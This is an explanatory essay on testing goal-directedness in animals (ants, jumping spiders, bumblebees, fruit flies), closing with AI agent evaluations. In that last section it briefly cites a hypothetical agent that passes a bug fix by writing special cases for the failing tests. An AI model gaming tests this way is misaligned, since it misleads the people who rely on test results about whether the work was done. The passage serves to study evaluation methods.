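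Ants can also learn about food sources before they need the information. *Ants combine object affordance with latent learning to make efficient foraging decisions* reports that ants remembered whether access to a feeder was restricted and combined this memory with the presence of nestmates when deciding where to go. The ants may have expected the feeder to be crowded, but, as the paper acknowledges, they could also have been following a rule to go elsewhere whenever they remembered restricted access and met other ants on the path.

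### Spiders that choose a route in advance

The most convincing case of an arthropod heading for something out of sight comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. According to *Extended spider cognition*, a *Portia* stalking a spider in its web may lose sight of the prey while taking a long detour to a point above the web, then lower itself on a thread. This behaviour could be an evolved routine for approaching webs, so experimenters built routes that don't resemble a web.

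Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson put prey in one of two trays, each reachable only along a bent metal rod. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes how a spider looked around from a pedestal, then climbed down and walked to the rod that led to the prey, even when it had to move away from the prey to get there. The spider kept going when it could no longer see the prey.

In 2016, Fiona Cross and Jackson used a similar design, which *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes in detail. From the top of a tower, the spider could see lures made from prey spiders at the end of one walkway and dead leaves of a similar size at the end of the other. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and walk away from them to the start of the correct walkway.

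All 15 spider-eating species of jumping spider tested chose the correct walkway significantly more often than chance. According to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, the spiders could neither see nor smell the prey after coming down. A controller that turns towards prey would fail, because the prey is out of sight and the route starts in the wrong direction. Path integration alone would also fail, because the spider has never walked to the prey and so has no running sum from an earlier visit.

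A controller simpler than a planner could pass the test. It would follow the walkway by eye from the prey back to where the walkway begins, remember that spot and go there. The same paper reports that the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down, which is how such a controller would behave. It would need to remember only one place for a short time, and wouldn't have to predict the rest of the journey. But unlike any of the ant controllers, it would choose its first steps because of where the walkway leads.

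These experiments don't show whether the spider still wants the prey when it sets off along the walkway. An experimenter could let it see both kinds of display and then, once it had climbed down, feed it until it refused more prey. A spider following a remembered instruction would still go to the walkway, while one acting to get a meal should lose interest. The experimenter could also feed some spiders before they climbed the tower, to check that a full spider normally ignores the lures.

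## Whether bees can solve a problem they were not trained to solve

Evolution has had time to give ants a special routine for walking home and *Portia* one for stalking other spiders. Researchers have tried to rule out such routines by giving bumblebees tasks that bees don't meet in the wild, in which they have to move an object to get sugar. If a bee does the right thing at the first opportunity, without training, neither instinct nor past reward can fully explain it. The bee may have worked out what its action would cause, as the instrumental criterion requires. It may instead have succeeded by luck, or by responding at each step to something it could see.

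### Pulling strings

Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, taught bumblebees to drink from blue artificial flowers and then put the flowers under a low transparent table. A string ran from each flower to the table's edge, so a bee could drag the flower out. None of 291 bees untrained in string pulling did this in their first five minutes, and they typically tried to reach the flower through the tabletop. When 25 of them had a second chance, two succeeded, both by accidentally moving the string while trying to reach under the table. In three colonies where no bee had learned to pull the string, none of the 165 bees that foraged around the tables discovered how.

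With help, most bees could learn to pull strings. The experimenters successfully trained 23 of 40 bees by moving the flower further under the table in four stages, which took about five hours per bee. In another group, 15 of 25 bees succeeded after watching a trained bee pull strings ten times.

These bees could have solved the task without knowing that the string was attached to the flower. Each tug brings the flower closer, and if seeing it approach rewards the bee, the bee will keep tugging until it reaches the sugar. This is called perceptual feedback. To test for it, Alem and colleagues coiled 14 cm of string under the table, so that the first tugs only took up slack and the flower stayed still. None of 27 bees that had watched a demonstrator solved this version. Watching had apparently taught bees where to go, and they learned to pull by trial and error once there.

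Three of eight bees that had already pulled strings more than 20 times solved the coiled version. They may have understood the task, but another test suggests they had learned to pull whenever they saw a string. Alem and colleagues attached strings to colourless caps of sugar instead of blue flowers. Only two of 15 newly trained bees got the sugar, but 11 of the same 15 did after another two days of practice, probably because the string itself had become a cue for pulling. A bee that responds to this cue will also pull a coiled string.

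Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, tested whether practised bees at least know that the string has to be connected to the flower. Their bees chose between two flowers under a table, one with a string attached and the other with a gap between string and flower. The researchers glued the strings down so that the draught from the bees' wings wouldn't move them. Pulling therefore brought neither flower closer, so the bees couldn't use perceptual feedback to choose.

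| Training | Strings in the test | First choice was the connected string | Choices over the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower without a string | Straight | 10 of 21 bees | No preference |
| White string | Straight, with the loose piece off to one side | 13 of 18 | 76% connected |
| White string | Straight, with the loose piece in line with its flower | 17 of 18 | 79% connected |
| Green string | As above | 7 of 10 | 61% connected |
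| Blue string | As above | 14 of 16 | Mostly connected |
| White string, with tape hiding it under the table's edge | As above | 10 of 15 | 82% connected |
| As above, with a second table hiding the string after each pull | As above | 5 of 10 | Mostly disconnected |
| White string | Connected string coiled, loose one straight | 11 of 20 | No preference |
| White string | Both coiled | 10 of 19 | No preference |

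The trained bees' results are impressive except in the last three rows. Wen and colleagues think the bees had memorised the lollipop shape of a string joined to a disc, which they saw during training around the time they drank, and that in the test they chose whatever looked most like it. Bees that had never seen this shape well had no preference for the connected string on their first choice, and bees that knew it well lost their preference when a coil in the string changed the shape.

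Poor eyesight does not convincingly explain the results with coiled strings, because 17 of 18 bees chose correctly between straight strings with a gap of only 1 cm, the same gap as in both coiled tests. But a bee might know that strings must be connected and still be unable to trace one through four turns. The experiment with the second table is weaker than the others, because 12 of the 22 bees trained for it never pulled a string in the test. Wen and colleagues claim that bees don't need to connect means and ends to pass these tests, but accept that bees might be able to do so in some other task.

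### Improving on a demonstration

Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Data from: Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, compared several ways for bumblebees to learn to move a ball to the middle of a platform to get sugar. Bees that watched a live or model bee move the ball learned more efficiently than bees that saw it moved by a hidden magnet or saw no demonstration.

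The observers also did something they hadn't seen, so they were clearly not copying movements. According to PBS's *Bees can use tools and train other bees to use them too* (2017), the demonstrator always moved the farthest ball because the experimenters had glued down the two nearer ones. The observers used the nearest ball, even when it was black and the demonstrator's had been yellow. The Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017) reports that bees tended to pull the ball while walking backwards, although the model bee had pushed it forwards.

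Loukola and colleagues described this as finding a better route, but the bees needn't have compared any routes. A bee that has learned that sugar comes from the middle of the platform will probably go there first, and the first ball it then meets is the one nearest the middle. Both the ball and the middle of the platform were in view, so the bee could also have corrected the ball's course by sight. The experiment rules out strict imitation, but it isn't much evidence that the bees foresaw anything.

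Another result suggests a limit to what bees can work out alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* notes that some untrained bees had pulled strings, rolled balls and opened a simple puzzle box without a demonstrator. The experimenters therefore built a box that took two steps to open, modelled on a series of locks in which only the last led to a reward. Bees could learn to open it from others but didn't work it out alone. A bee that has to roll a ball somewhere and then climb onto it faces a similar difficulty, since it gets no reward for rolling the ball until it climbs on.

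### Using a ball as a step

More than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of a chimpanzee's reach and left boxes nearby. The chimpanzee eventually stacked the boxes and climbed up. On 4 June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and four colleagues published a version of this experiment with bumblebees in *Science*.

Prisco, in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (2026), describes the arena, a round chamber about 10 cm across and 3.2 cm high. A bee could walk in it but not fly, and couldn't touch the ceiling from the floor. The "flower", a blue ring, was on the ceiling above one of four pits in the floor, each shaped to hold a small foam ball. To reach the flower, the bee had to roll the ball into the pit under the ring and climb onto the ball.

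Three groups of bees took the test, in which they had to push a ball off a blue ring to drink sugar from it. Before the test, each bee in the first group had drunk from the ring on the floor with a ball nearby. The second group had experience of the ring but not the ball, and the third had experience of neither. About 75% of the first group solved the problem, and none in the other two groups did.

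*Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the study's public dataset, confirms that each bee had a single trial of up to 15 minutes, so the bees couldn't have learned the solution from earlier rewarded attempts. For the same reason, it matters little that press accounts differ on whether the ring on the ceiling held any sugar. NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026) describes a blue circle without sugar water, while Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* (2026) describes a ring with a sugary centre.

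A bee could still use trial and error within a single trial. Bhambore told Prisco that the bees did not, but Loukola told NPR that some of them "needed more time and made more errors", and the dataset has a column recording each bee's failed attempts to reach the ring.

### What the bees had been taught

Bhambore says in the University of Oulu press release *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026) that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball." According to the press release, they had learned that the blue flower meant sugar and that the ball was harmless and could be moved. *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees* (Bownds, 2026) reprints the journal's summary, which likewise mentions only that the bees had experienced the flower and played with a ball.

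The dataset describes a third kind of experience, in which bees "displaced the ball to access reward". Loukola confirmed this to Prisco. So the successful bees had learned to move a ball to get sugar. A foam ball pushed off a ring presumably rolls, which makes Bhambore's statement misleading at best. But nobody had taught the bees to bring a ball to a flower, put it in a pit or stand on it.

In *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* (2026), Nichola Raihani, who writes books about animal intelligence, points out that bees succeeded only if they had previously moved the ball to get food. She suspects that the solution depends on a learned association between moving the ball and getting food, and that the bees can't reason their way to it otherwise.

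Loukola doesn't seem to have answered her directly, but he has explained what he thinks the training did. He told Prisco that the bees had to get used to the ball, because they would fear it as a new object, and had to know that blue meant sugar. He said they "didn't need to understand anything about that task" when they pushed the ball off the ring, but had to have a goal in mind in the real test.

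The three groups can't show whether Loukola or Raihani is right. The bees that failed had never encountered the ball, so they lacked both the familiarity that Loukola thinks was important and the rewarded pushing that Raihani does. Settling the question would take a fourth group that drank from the ring and got used to the ball but never had to move the ball to drink. Raihani's explanation would be wrong if those bees solved the problem, and would look much stronger if they ignored the ball.

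Even if the bees had learned to associate moving the ball with getting food, that would explain only why they started pushing it, not which way they pushed. If anything, their training favoured the wrong direction, because they had earned sugar by moving the ball away from the blue ring and now had to move it towards one.

One could object that the bees had also seen the ball close to the ring whenever they drank. It was nearby in the first stage of training, and in the second it had just rolled off the ring. A bee might therefore push the ball around until the scene looked as it had when the bee used to get sugar, much as Wen and colleagues' bees looked for a lollipop. The experimenters could test this by removing the ball before each drink during training.

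### Could the bees have been playing?

Bumblebees roll balls without being rewarded for it, apparently for fun. Raihani raises such play as a rival explanation, and Loukola accepted in his interview with NPR that the first experiment couldn't rule it out. A bee could roll the ball aimlessly until the ball happened to drop into the right pit. The bee would then be near a ball with a blue ring directly above it, and a bee that wants to reach something blue might well climb up.

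A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that a playing bee can get the ball out of a pit again, and that each time the ball drops it is equally likely to land in any of the four. The chance that it has landed in the right pit at least once after n drops is

1 − (3/4)^n

After five drops the chance of success is 0.76, which is about the success rate the researchers observed. Five drops in 15 minutes doesn't seem like many for an animal that likes rolling balls. The failure of the other two groups is also consistent with this explanation, since bees that had never encountered a ball may have been too wary to play with it.

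Direct visual guidance could also explain the first experiment. The ring was in view, so a bee could have pushed the ball towards it and corrected each error by eye, as a fly corrects its heading towards a post. Bhambore and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a barrier that hid the ring from the ball's starting position. The bee first had to find the ring, then go back for the ball, take it through a small opening and roll it into the pit on the other side. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* (2026) gives the result as 16 of 22 bees, and so does Smithsonian magazine. (Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (2026) attaches the same numbers to the basic task.)

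The ring was out of view at the start, so a bee that could only steer towards a visible ring would have had nothing to guide it. But once the ball was through the opening, the ring was in view again. A bee that played with the ball until it went through by chance could then have steered towards the ring by sight.

In another version, Bhambore and colleagues lengthened the route by putting several barriers and compartments between the ball and the ring. They also tested some bees in the same arena without a ring, to check whether the bees were only playing. A bee that rolls balls for fun should get the ball to the last compartment about as often whether or not the blue ring is there.

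More success with the ring present would show that the ring matters, but not that the bees treat it as a destination. These bees had learned to move a ball when they were near something blue, so finding a blue ring might make them push harder and longer, which would get the ball through more barriers. To rule this out, the experimenters needed a test in which every bee had found a ring and only the ball's direction counted.

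### The choice between two compartments

The third experiment gave bees a problem they had not been trained to solve. The arena had a compartment at each end, both behind barriers, and one contained a blue ring. Each bee first explored the arena and could find out where the ring was. The experimenters then put the ball in the middle, where the bee could not see into either compartment, and ended the trial when the ball entered one of them. According to Refractor, 23 of 30 bees rolled the ball into the compartment with the ring.

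If the bees had been guessing, each would have had a 50% chance of being right. The probability that at least 23 of 30 would be right is

[C(30,23) + C(30,24) + … + C(30,30)] / 2^30 = 2,804,012 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.003

Here C(30,23) is the number of ways to choose which 23 of the 30 bees are right. A result this good would happen by chance about once in 380 experiments. Play or general excitement would send the ball each way equally often, so neither explains the result. Raihani finds this experiment the most convincing and considers the experiments as a whole hard to dismiss.

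The figure of 0.003 is based on where the balls ended up, which may not be where the bees first pushed them. Refractor reports that 16 of the 23 successful bees went directly to the correct side. The other seven successful bees apparently started the wrong way and then turned round. If the seven bees that failed also started the wrong way, only 16 of 30 bees started in the right direction, and bees guessing at random would do at least that well 43% of the time. If the seven that failed all started the right way, the number is 23. The true number must be between 16 and 23, and someone could work it out from the video tracking of each trial in the dataset.

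The bees could still walk over to the compartments and inspect them during the test, so a bee that turned round may have looked again. The dataset records how often each bee inspected them, whether its last inspection before moving the ball was of the correct side, and whether it made further inspections between pushes. A bee that checks behind a barrier, walks back to the ball and pushes it towards the place it has just seen needs to remember only one direction for a few seconds. This is still more than steering by sight, and it fits what James Nieh, a bee researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Prisco: the bees can "remember a hidden goal location and manipulate an object in relation to that goal."

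Smell is another possibility, because a barrier that blocks the view may let an odour past. Wen and colleagues threw away their strings and flowers after each test for this reason. Taking the ring out of the arena just before the ball goes in would deal with both problems, since the bee would have nothing to smell or check.

### Bringing the ball without knowing what it is for

Even if the bees did remember where the ring was and took the ball there on purpose, they might not have known that the ball would help them reach it. A bee might instead have three tendencies: it moves balls because this has led to sugar, it returns to places where it has seen blue, and it climbs on whatever brings it closer to something blue overhead. Together, these would make it take hold of the ball, head for the ring and climb up when it got there. Such a bee could pass every one of the tests without ever predicting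 that a ball in the pit would put the ring within reach.

Each of this explanation's three parts was chosen with the result in mind, so their simplicity alone is not a reason to prefer it. But it makes different predictions from the idea that the bee is building a step. If the experimenters had already fixed a ball under the ring, a bee that wanted a step should climb it and ignore the loose ball, whereas a bee with the three tendencies might bring the loose ball anyway. If the ring were on the floor and uncovered, bringing the ball would be pointless and might even cover the sugar.

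Bhambore told Scientific American that his group would like to do a related experiment in which bees would have to choose between an object that works as a step and others that don't. *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task* describes an earlier experiment in which bees learned to choose between balls of different colours, and what they had previously learned affected how well they generalized. If a bee chose the useful object because it resembled the ball from training, that would not show that it knows what makes a step useful. The best version of the experiment would offer a familiar ball too small to stand on and an unfamiliar block of the right height.

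Bhambore said that a few bees did not use the ball, but hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the ring directly. The researchers couldn't count this as a success and left it out of the paper. It could be goal-directed action, since these bees pursued the same result by a different method, but attraction to blue would also take a bee up to the ceiling if it could find a way there, and bees are used to clinging to flowers. The observation is more useful as a warning about the success rates, because some of the bees that "failed" were evidently trying to get the sugar without the tool.

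Other bees may have failed for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, and Loukola suggests stress, hunger or lack of motivation. McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026), in *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less*, gave a different species of bumblebee artificial flowers of unfamiliar shapes. Bees in a cluttered arena took longer to find these flowers and were less likely to land on them. The barriers in the ball experiments also cluttered the arena, so a bee might fail there because it never found the ring.

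Chittka told Prisco that the bees had outdone Köhler's chimpanzees, because in some of the experiments they couldn't see the target when they started moving the ball. He compared them to a person who sees that a lightbulb needs changing, fetches a ladder from another room and brings it back to the right place. His opinion carries some weight because he co-wrote both string-pulling studies, which concluded that bees did not understand what they were doing. But the comparison assumes that the bees moved the ball because they expected it to help them reach the target, which still has to be shown. A person fetches a ladder because they expect to be able to reach the bulb from it, and wouldn't fetch it if the bulb were already within reach.

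One group of researchers ran all the experiments with the ball as a step, and no independent replication or formal comment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A replication could add the missing fourth group of bees and a test with the ball already fixed in place, with little extra work. No one has put bees off the sugar before the test, so the goal criterion has not been tested in this task.

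## What recordings from the fly brain add to behavioural tests

A bee that rolls a ball towards a hidden ring could be following any of several simple programs, and researchers have only been able to rule one out by devising another behavioural test. For fruit flies, they also have a cell-by-cell map of the brain's wiring, and they can record from chosen cells, silence them or make them fire while the fly walks.

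A hot, hungry fly will often walk hundreds of body lengths in a straight line, in a seemingly arbitrary direction. Biologists call this menotaxis. In the laboratory, experimenters hold the fly in place on top of a floating ball and show it a bright bar that moves around a screen as the fly turns, as the sun would appear to. If they suddenly shift the bar by 90 degrees, the fly usually turns until the bar is back where it was. The turn would look the same whether the fly was comparing an internal compass with a stored direction or just keeping the bar at a certain place in its field of view, which is perceptual feedback with an adjustable setting.

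### How the fly compares two directions

Two studies published together in *Nature* located the comparison in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. The studies are *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024).

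The mechanism has three main parts. EPG cells form a ring with one active patch, which signals the fly's heading by moving round like a compass needle as the fly turns. FC2 cells signal the goal direction by the position of an active patch along a row of columns. PFL3 cells receive both signals and make the fly turn. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* had already suggested this role for PFL3 cells from the wiring alone.

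Mussells Pires and colleagues shifted the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds to separate heading from goal. The EPG patch moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 patch on average stayed where it was. These results come from 14 trials in five flies for the EPG cells and 17 trials in seven flies for the FC2 cells, and include only trials in which the fly later turned back.

The resulting turn is roughly

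turn to the right = k × sin(goal − heading)

Angles run clockwise from north, and k sets how strongly the fly steers. If a fly faces north (0°) and its goal is at 60°, the sine is 0.87, so it turns right at 87% of the maximum rate. If it overshoots to 80°, the sine is −0.34 and it turns back left.

The brain gets this sine by making two comparisons. In Westeinde and colleagues' model, one group of PFL3 cells receives a copy of the heading rotated 67.5 degrees clockwise, and another group a copy rotated equally far anticlockwise. Each group is more active the better its copy matches the goal. If a cosine measures the match, the difference between the groups is

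cos(goal − heading − 67.5°) − cos(goal − heading + 67.5°) = 1.85 × sin(goal − heading)

For the fly facing north, this is 0.99 − (−0.61) = 1.60, so the right-turning group has the stronger output. Real PFL3 cells add their two inputs and then respond disproportionately to a large total. Without that disproportionate response, the sum over all the cells would be the same whichever way the fly faced.

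Under the sine rule, a fly facing directly away from its goal would not turn, because sin 180° = 0. But Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turned at least as fast after a 180-degree shift as after a 90-degree one. The likely reason is a fourth group of cells, PFL2, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When the researchers stimulated these cells, flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and stepped backwards if they had been walking forwards. The PFL2 cells seem to speed up the turn when the error is large, and the PFL3 cells seem to set its direction.

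### Moving the goal with a laser

The recordings alone don't show that the FC2 cells steer the fly. Their activity could be a by-product of walking straight, such as a running average of recent headings, which might also stay the same for two seconds. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that the FC2 patch can move quickly, which is evidence against a slow average but not against every kind of by-product. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the researchers had inferred each fly's goal from the direction it kept walking in.

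They therefore set the goal signal themselves. They genetically altered the FC2 cells so that light would activate them, then aimed a laser at one of two places in the row of columns, about half the row's length apart. If position in the row stands for direction, moving the laser between these places should make a fly switch between two headings about 180 degrees apart. In 16 flies, the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. Ten control flies that lacked the light-sensitive protein got the same laser treatment and did not switch headings in this way.

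Flies with stimulated FC2 cells tended to settle on a heading, and took longer to reach it the further away they started, as expected if the laser had given them a target rather than simply forced them to turn. By contrast, when the researchers stimulated PFL3 cells on one side of the brain, the flies turned towards that side during the two seconds of stimulation.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters decided which FC2 cells were active. The fly's heading could not have caused the pattern, and neither could a factor that affects both, such as walking speed. The same reasoning applies to probes that read a goal from a language model's internal states.

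Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, gave 17 tethered monarch butterflies small shocks whenever they flew within 90 degrees of their preferred direction. The butterflies adopted new directions, about 130 degrees away on average. Twenty neurons changed their tuning when the goal changed but not when the researchers moved an artificial sun, and 13 heading neurons did the opposite. This is a convincing way to find a goal signal, but nobody altered those 20 neurons to see whether the butterfly would change course.

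Even the laser experiment shows only that FC2 activity *can* set a fly's direction. To find out whether flies normally rely on that activity, researchers have to remove it. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) silenced FC2 cells in flies that were following an odour, and the flies became much worse at returning to it (*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*).

### One turn, several possible causes

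Mussells Pires and colleagues also used wind to show that a fly can reach the same heading in two ways, guided either by the wind itself or by its compass. They blew air at each fly from a fixed direction in its virtual world for 30 seconds, and the fly turned into the wind. They then switched off the air and shifted the bar by 180 degrees. Flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and some did so for all six directions tested. Flies with silenced EPG cells still turned into the wind while it was blowing but couldn't find its direction afterwards, which shows that only the later turn needed the compass.

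A behavioural test could have shown part of this without recordings, because switching off the wind tests whether the fly has stored a direction. But it doesn't identify the mechanism, and a fly may use a different one for a very similar task. According to *Innate visual attraction before, during and after escape from adverse substrates*, interfering with the fly's heading system abolishes menotaxis but not the ability to steer straight at a stripe. Recordings also have to come from the right cells. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that DNa02, a cell that carries steering commands out of the brain, receives goal signals from the central complex as well as signals driven directly by smell and temperature. A burst of activity in DNa02 could therefore come from either source.

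The timing of brain activity can help to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from reflexes. Biologists have usually explained odour-following in insects as a set of reflexes, in which the insect surges upwind when it smells the odour and zigzags across the wind when it loses it. Siliciano and colleagues put flies in a virtual corridor of vinegar odour, and the flies walked along its edge, repeatedly leaving the odour and coming back. In six flies, the patch of activity in the FC2 neurons began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way, while the fly was in clean air. A reflex triggered by the present smell can't explain that. When the researchers removed the odour, flies kept heading in the direction that used to lead back to it, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres.

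A fly may also have a goal that doesn't show in its behaviour for hours. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) kept flies walking on balls for a week or more. Many flies held roughly the same direction throughout, but some spent half a day or longer going another way. In one experiment, the researchers turned off the bar for three of the nights, and 29 flies wandered in circles for 12 hours. The next day, their direction differed from the previous day's by 28.6 degrees on average, compared with 23.9 degrees after nights with the bar on. If they had chosen at random, the average difference would have been about 90 degrees.

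A recording might not have done better. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 patch drift while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, so that goal may be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the strength of connections between cells. Weisman and colleagues have not yet found which cells hold the direction for days. They suggest that the direction could come from a permanent quirk in how an individual's brain developed, in which case the fly never learned its goal.

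### A direction is not an outcome

The direction that the FC2 cells signal is a goal in the engineer's sense, and the fly can change it. But a thermostat also has a setting that somebody can change. Nobody has yet applied the goal criterion to the fly's stored directions.

The most impressive experiments don't test whether flies pursue a heading because of its value to them. The flies stimulated with a laser took up headings that had never brought them anything, because the laser bypassed whatever normally sets the goal. Weisman and colleagues gave their flies sugar for walking fast enough, or on a timer, but never for walking in a particular direction.

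The odour experiments come closer to the instrumental criterion. Siliciano and colleagues let flies follow one stretch of odour, then gave them another at a different angle, which the flies rarely followed. They did much better if they first had a single training session in which walking in the new direction produced a puff of odour. In another test, flies followed an odour corridor and then received the same sequence of puffs regardless of what they did, and their preference for the old direction soon faded.

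This second test resembles contingency degradation, and the flies seem to pass. However, Siliciano and colleagues reproduced both results with a model that has no knowledge of cause and effect. Each time the simulated fly enters the odour, it updates a stored direction:

new memory = a × old memory + b × current heading

Here a and b are constants. When odour depends on where the fly walks, its headings at each entry are similar and the memory builds up. When the puffs come at random moments, the headings vary widely and largely cancel out. The rule uses only the direction the fly was facing when the odour arrived. To test it, an experimenter could turn the virtual world before each puff so that the fly faced a certain direction without having chosen it. By this rule, the fly should learn that direction just as well.

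Value may enter the system before the signal reaches the FC2 cells. In *How the fly holds a single goal*, Nanni and Lee (2026) simulated this part of the brain from its wiring diagram and gave it two competing goals. When the goals were equal, the FC2 cells kept both active, at 45% and 55%, and when they were unequal, the weaker one still kept 40%. The cells therefore seem to refine a goal that is set elsewhere, though Nanni and Lee couldn't rule out that very strong connections would make the cells select one goal. Value could also affect how hard the fly steers. Westeinde and colleagues speculate that the inputs to the steering cells might grow stronger for a "high-value remembered goal", which would mean a larger k in the formula.

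An outcome devaluation test could tell these possibilities apart. Researchers would let a fly learn the direction back to a vinegar corridor, then pair vinegar with shocks while the ball was locked, and finally record from the fly's FC2 cells as it walked in clean air. A control group would need the same vinegar and shocks at separate times, because smelling vinegar on the locked ball might itself overwrite the stored direction. If flies given the paired shocks still headed for the corridor, the stored direction would not depend on the value of what lay there. If the FC2 patch no longer pointed that way from the start of the walk, the value of vinegar would have affected the goal signal. If the patch still pointed there but the fly walked elsewhere, the value would be affecting the steering.

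### How the three views read the evidence

People who think that simple routines suffice can count the fly's steering circuit as a success for their view. Webb and her colleagues proposed similar neural networks before anyone had recorded from these cells in walking flies, and the account needs only a compass, a stored direction and a subtraction. The fly meets Webb's condition of acting towards a goal it can't currently perceive, at least after the wind stops. But the circuit doesn't predict what will happen when the fly arrives, and that kind of prediction would convince her.

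People who think insects act for outcomes can cite the seconds when the FC2 cells indicate the edge of the odour while the fly is still walking another way. During those seconds, the fly's brain represents something other than its present surroundings, much as Chittka's "offline processing" requires. But if Nanni and Lee's simulation is right, the FC2 cells are probably the wrong place to look for the comparison of outcomes that Menzel and Giurfa require for planning.

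Some philosophers define goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity, and the fly already met that definition when it corrected for the shifted bar. The recordings still bear on their theories. Nagel required a disturbance and its correction to be independent, and in the fly separate cells carry the heading and the goal, so an experimenter can change one without the other. McShea's account fits the recordings less well, because it puts much of the guidance in a field outside the organism. Once the wind has stopped, the fly can use the bar to tell which way it is facing, but only its memory specifies which direction to take.

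## Tests of goal-directedness already run on AI agents

Researchers can copy an artificial neural network exactly, read every number inside it, and rerun the same decision as often as they like, none of which they can do with a fly. But many evaluations of AI agents record little more than how often the agent succeeds. An AI agent here is a program that acts over several steps and receives the result of each step before choosing the next. Many current agents use a language model, which has learned to predict text, and connect it to software tools or a simulated world.

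### Why a success rate is not enough

Two agents can succeed equally often for different reasons, which is the starting point for Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*. One of their examples is a pair of agents that each fix a fault in a program. The first writes special cases that satisfy the failing tests, while the second repairs the fault itself. Both get full marks. In symbols,

M(first) = M(second), but φ(first) ≠ φ(second)

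where M is the score and φ is whatever property the experimenter cares about. Cherep and colleagues want behavioural tests whose results differ whenever φ does. They think researchers should look for these tests as students of animal behaviour do, by changing the surroundings and watching how the behaviour changes. The two imaginary larvae with stored and computed values fit this description, since they make the same choices during training and differ only after someone spoils the apple.

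They also cite a robotics study in which simple oscillators that ignored their sensors did about as well on walking benchmarks as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse and the oscillators carried on. The noise revealed a difference that the benchmarks had not, but such a test can also mislead. The oscillators coped because they ignored their sensors, much as Smith's mud wasps kept building when he raised the ground. An agent that behaves the same after a change may be pursuing its goal despite the change, or may not have detected it.

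Cherep and colleagues tested AI agents by altering the pages of a web shop to change prices, ratings and "nudges", which are details of presentation that tend to sway a choice. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all three. Responding to a lower price makes sense if the agent is trying to save the customer money, but responding to a nudge is more like following a cue, because the nudge doesn't make the product any better.

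### Predicting behaviour from a supposed goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The supposed goal gives the mouse a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The predicted chance that it moves towards the cheese is then

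P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β is how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The experimenter picks the β that fits best, so the measure doesn't assume that a goal-directed mouse is a perfect one. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is 0.69, which predicts exactly 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually did, minus the same figure for random guessing:

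(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any goal the agent can't affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tried this on simulated agents crossing a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind blowing towards it. The score fell towards 0 as they made the agents' moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even though the agents still behaved optimally. This seems right, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the program could search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agents were heading for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal described their behaviour better.

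The measure can't replace outcome devaluation. The two larvae get the same score before anyone spoils the apple, and afterwards the one that keeps turning towards it would still score as high as the one that avoids it. This is because the measure gives the same goal-directedness score for reliably getting the worst outcome as for reliably getting the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives a negative score to anything worse than random, which would separate the two larvae.

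A goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variables are chosen. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation scores as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. The score also doesn't show why an agent falls short of a goal. For example, a mouse that finds the cheese only 80% of the time may not want it very much, or may have a poor sense of smell.

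### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

This is the capability confound, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove it by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

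A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if that was not very well.

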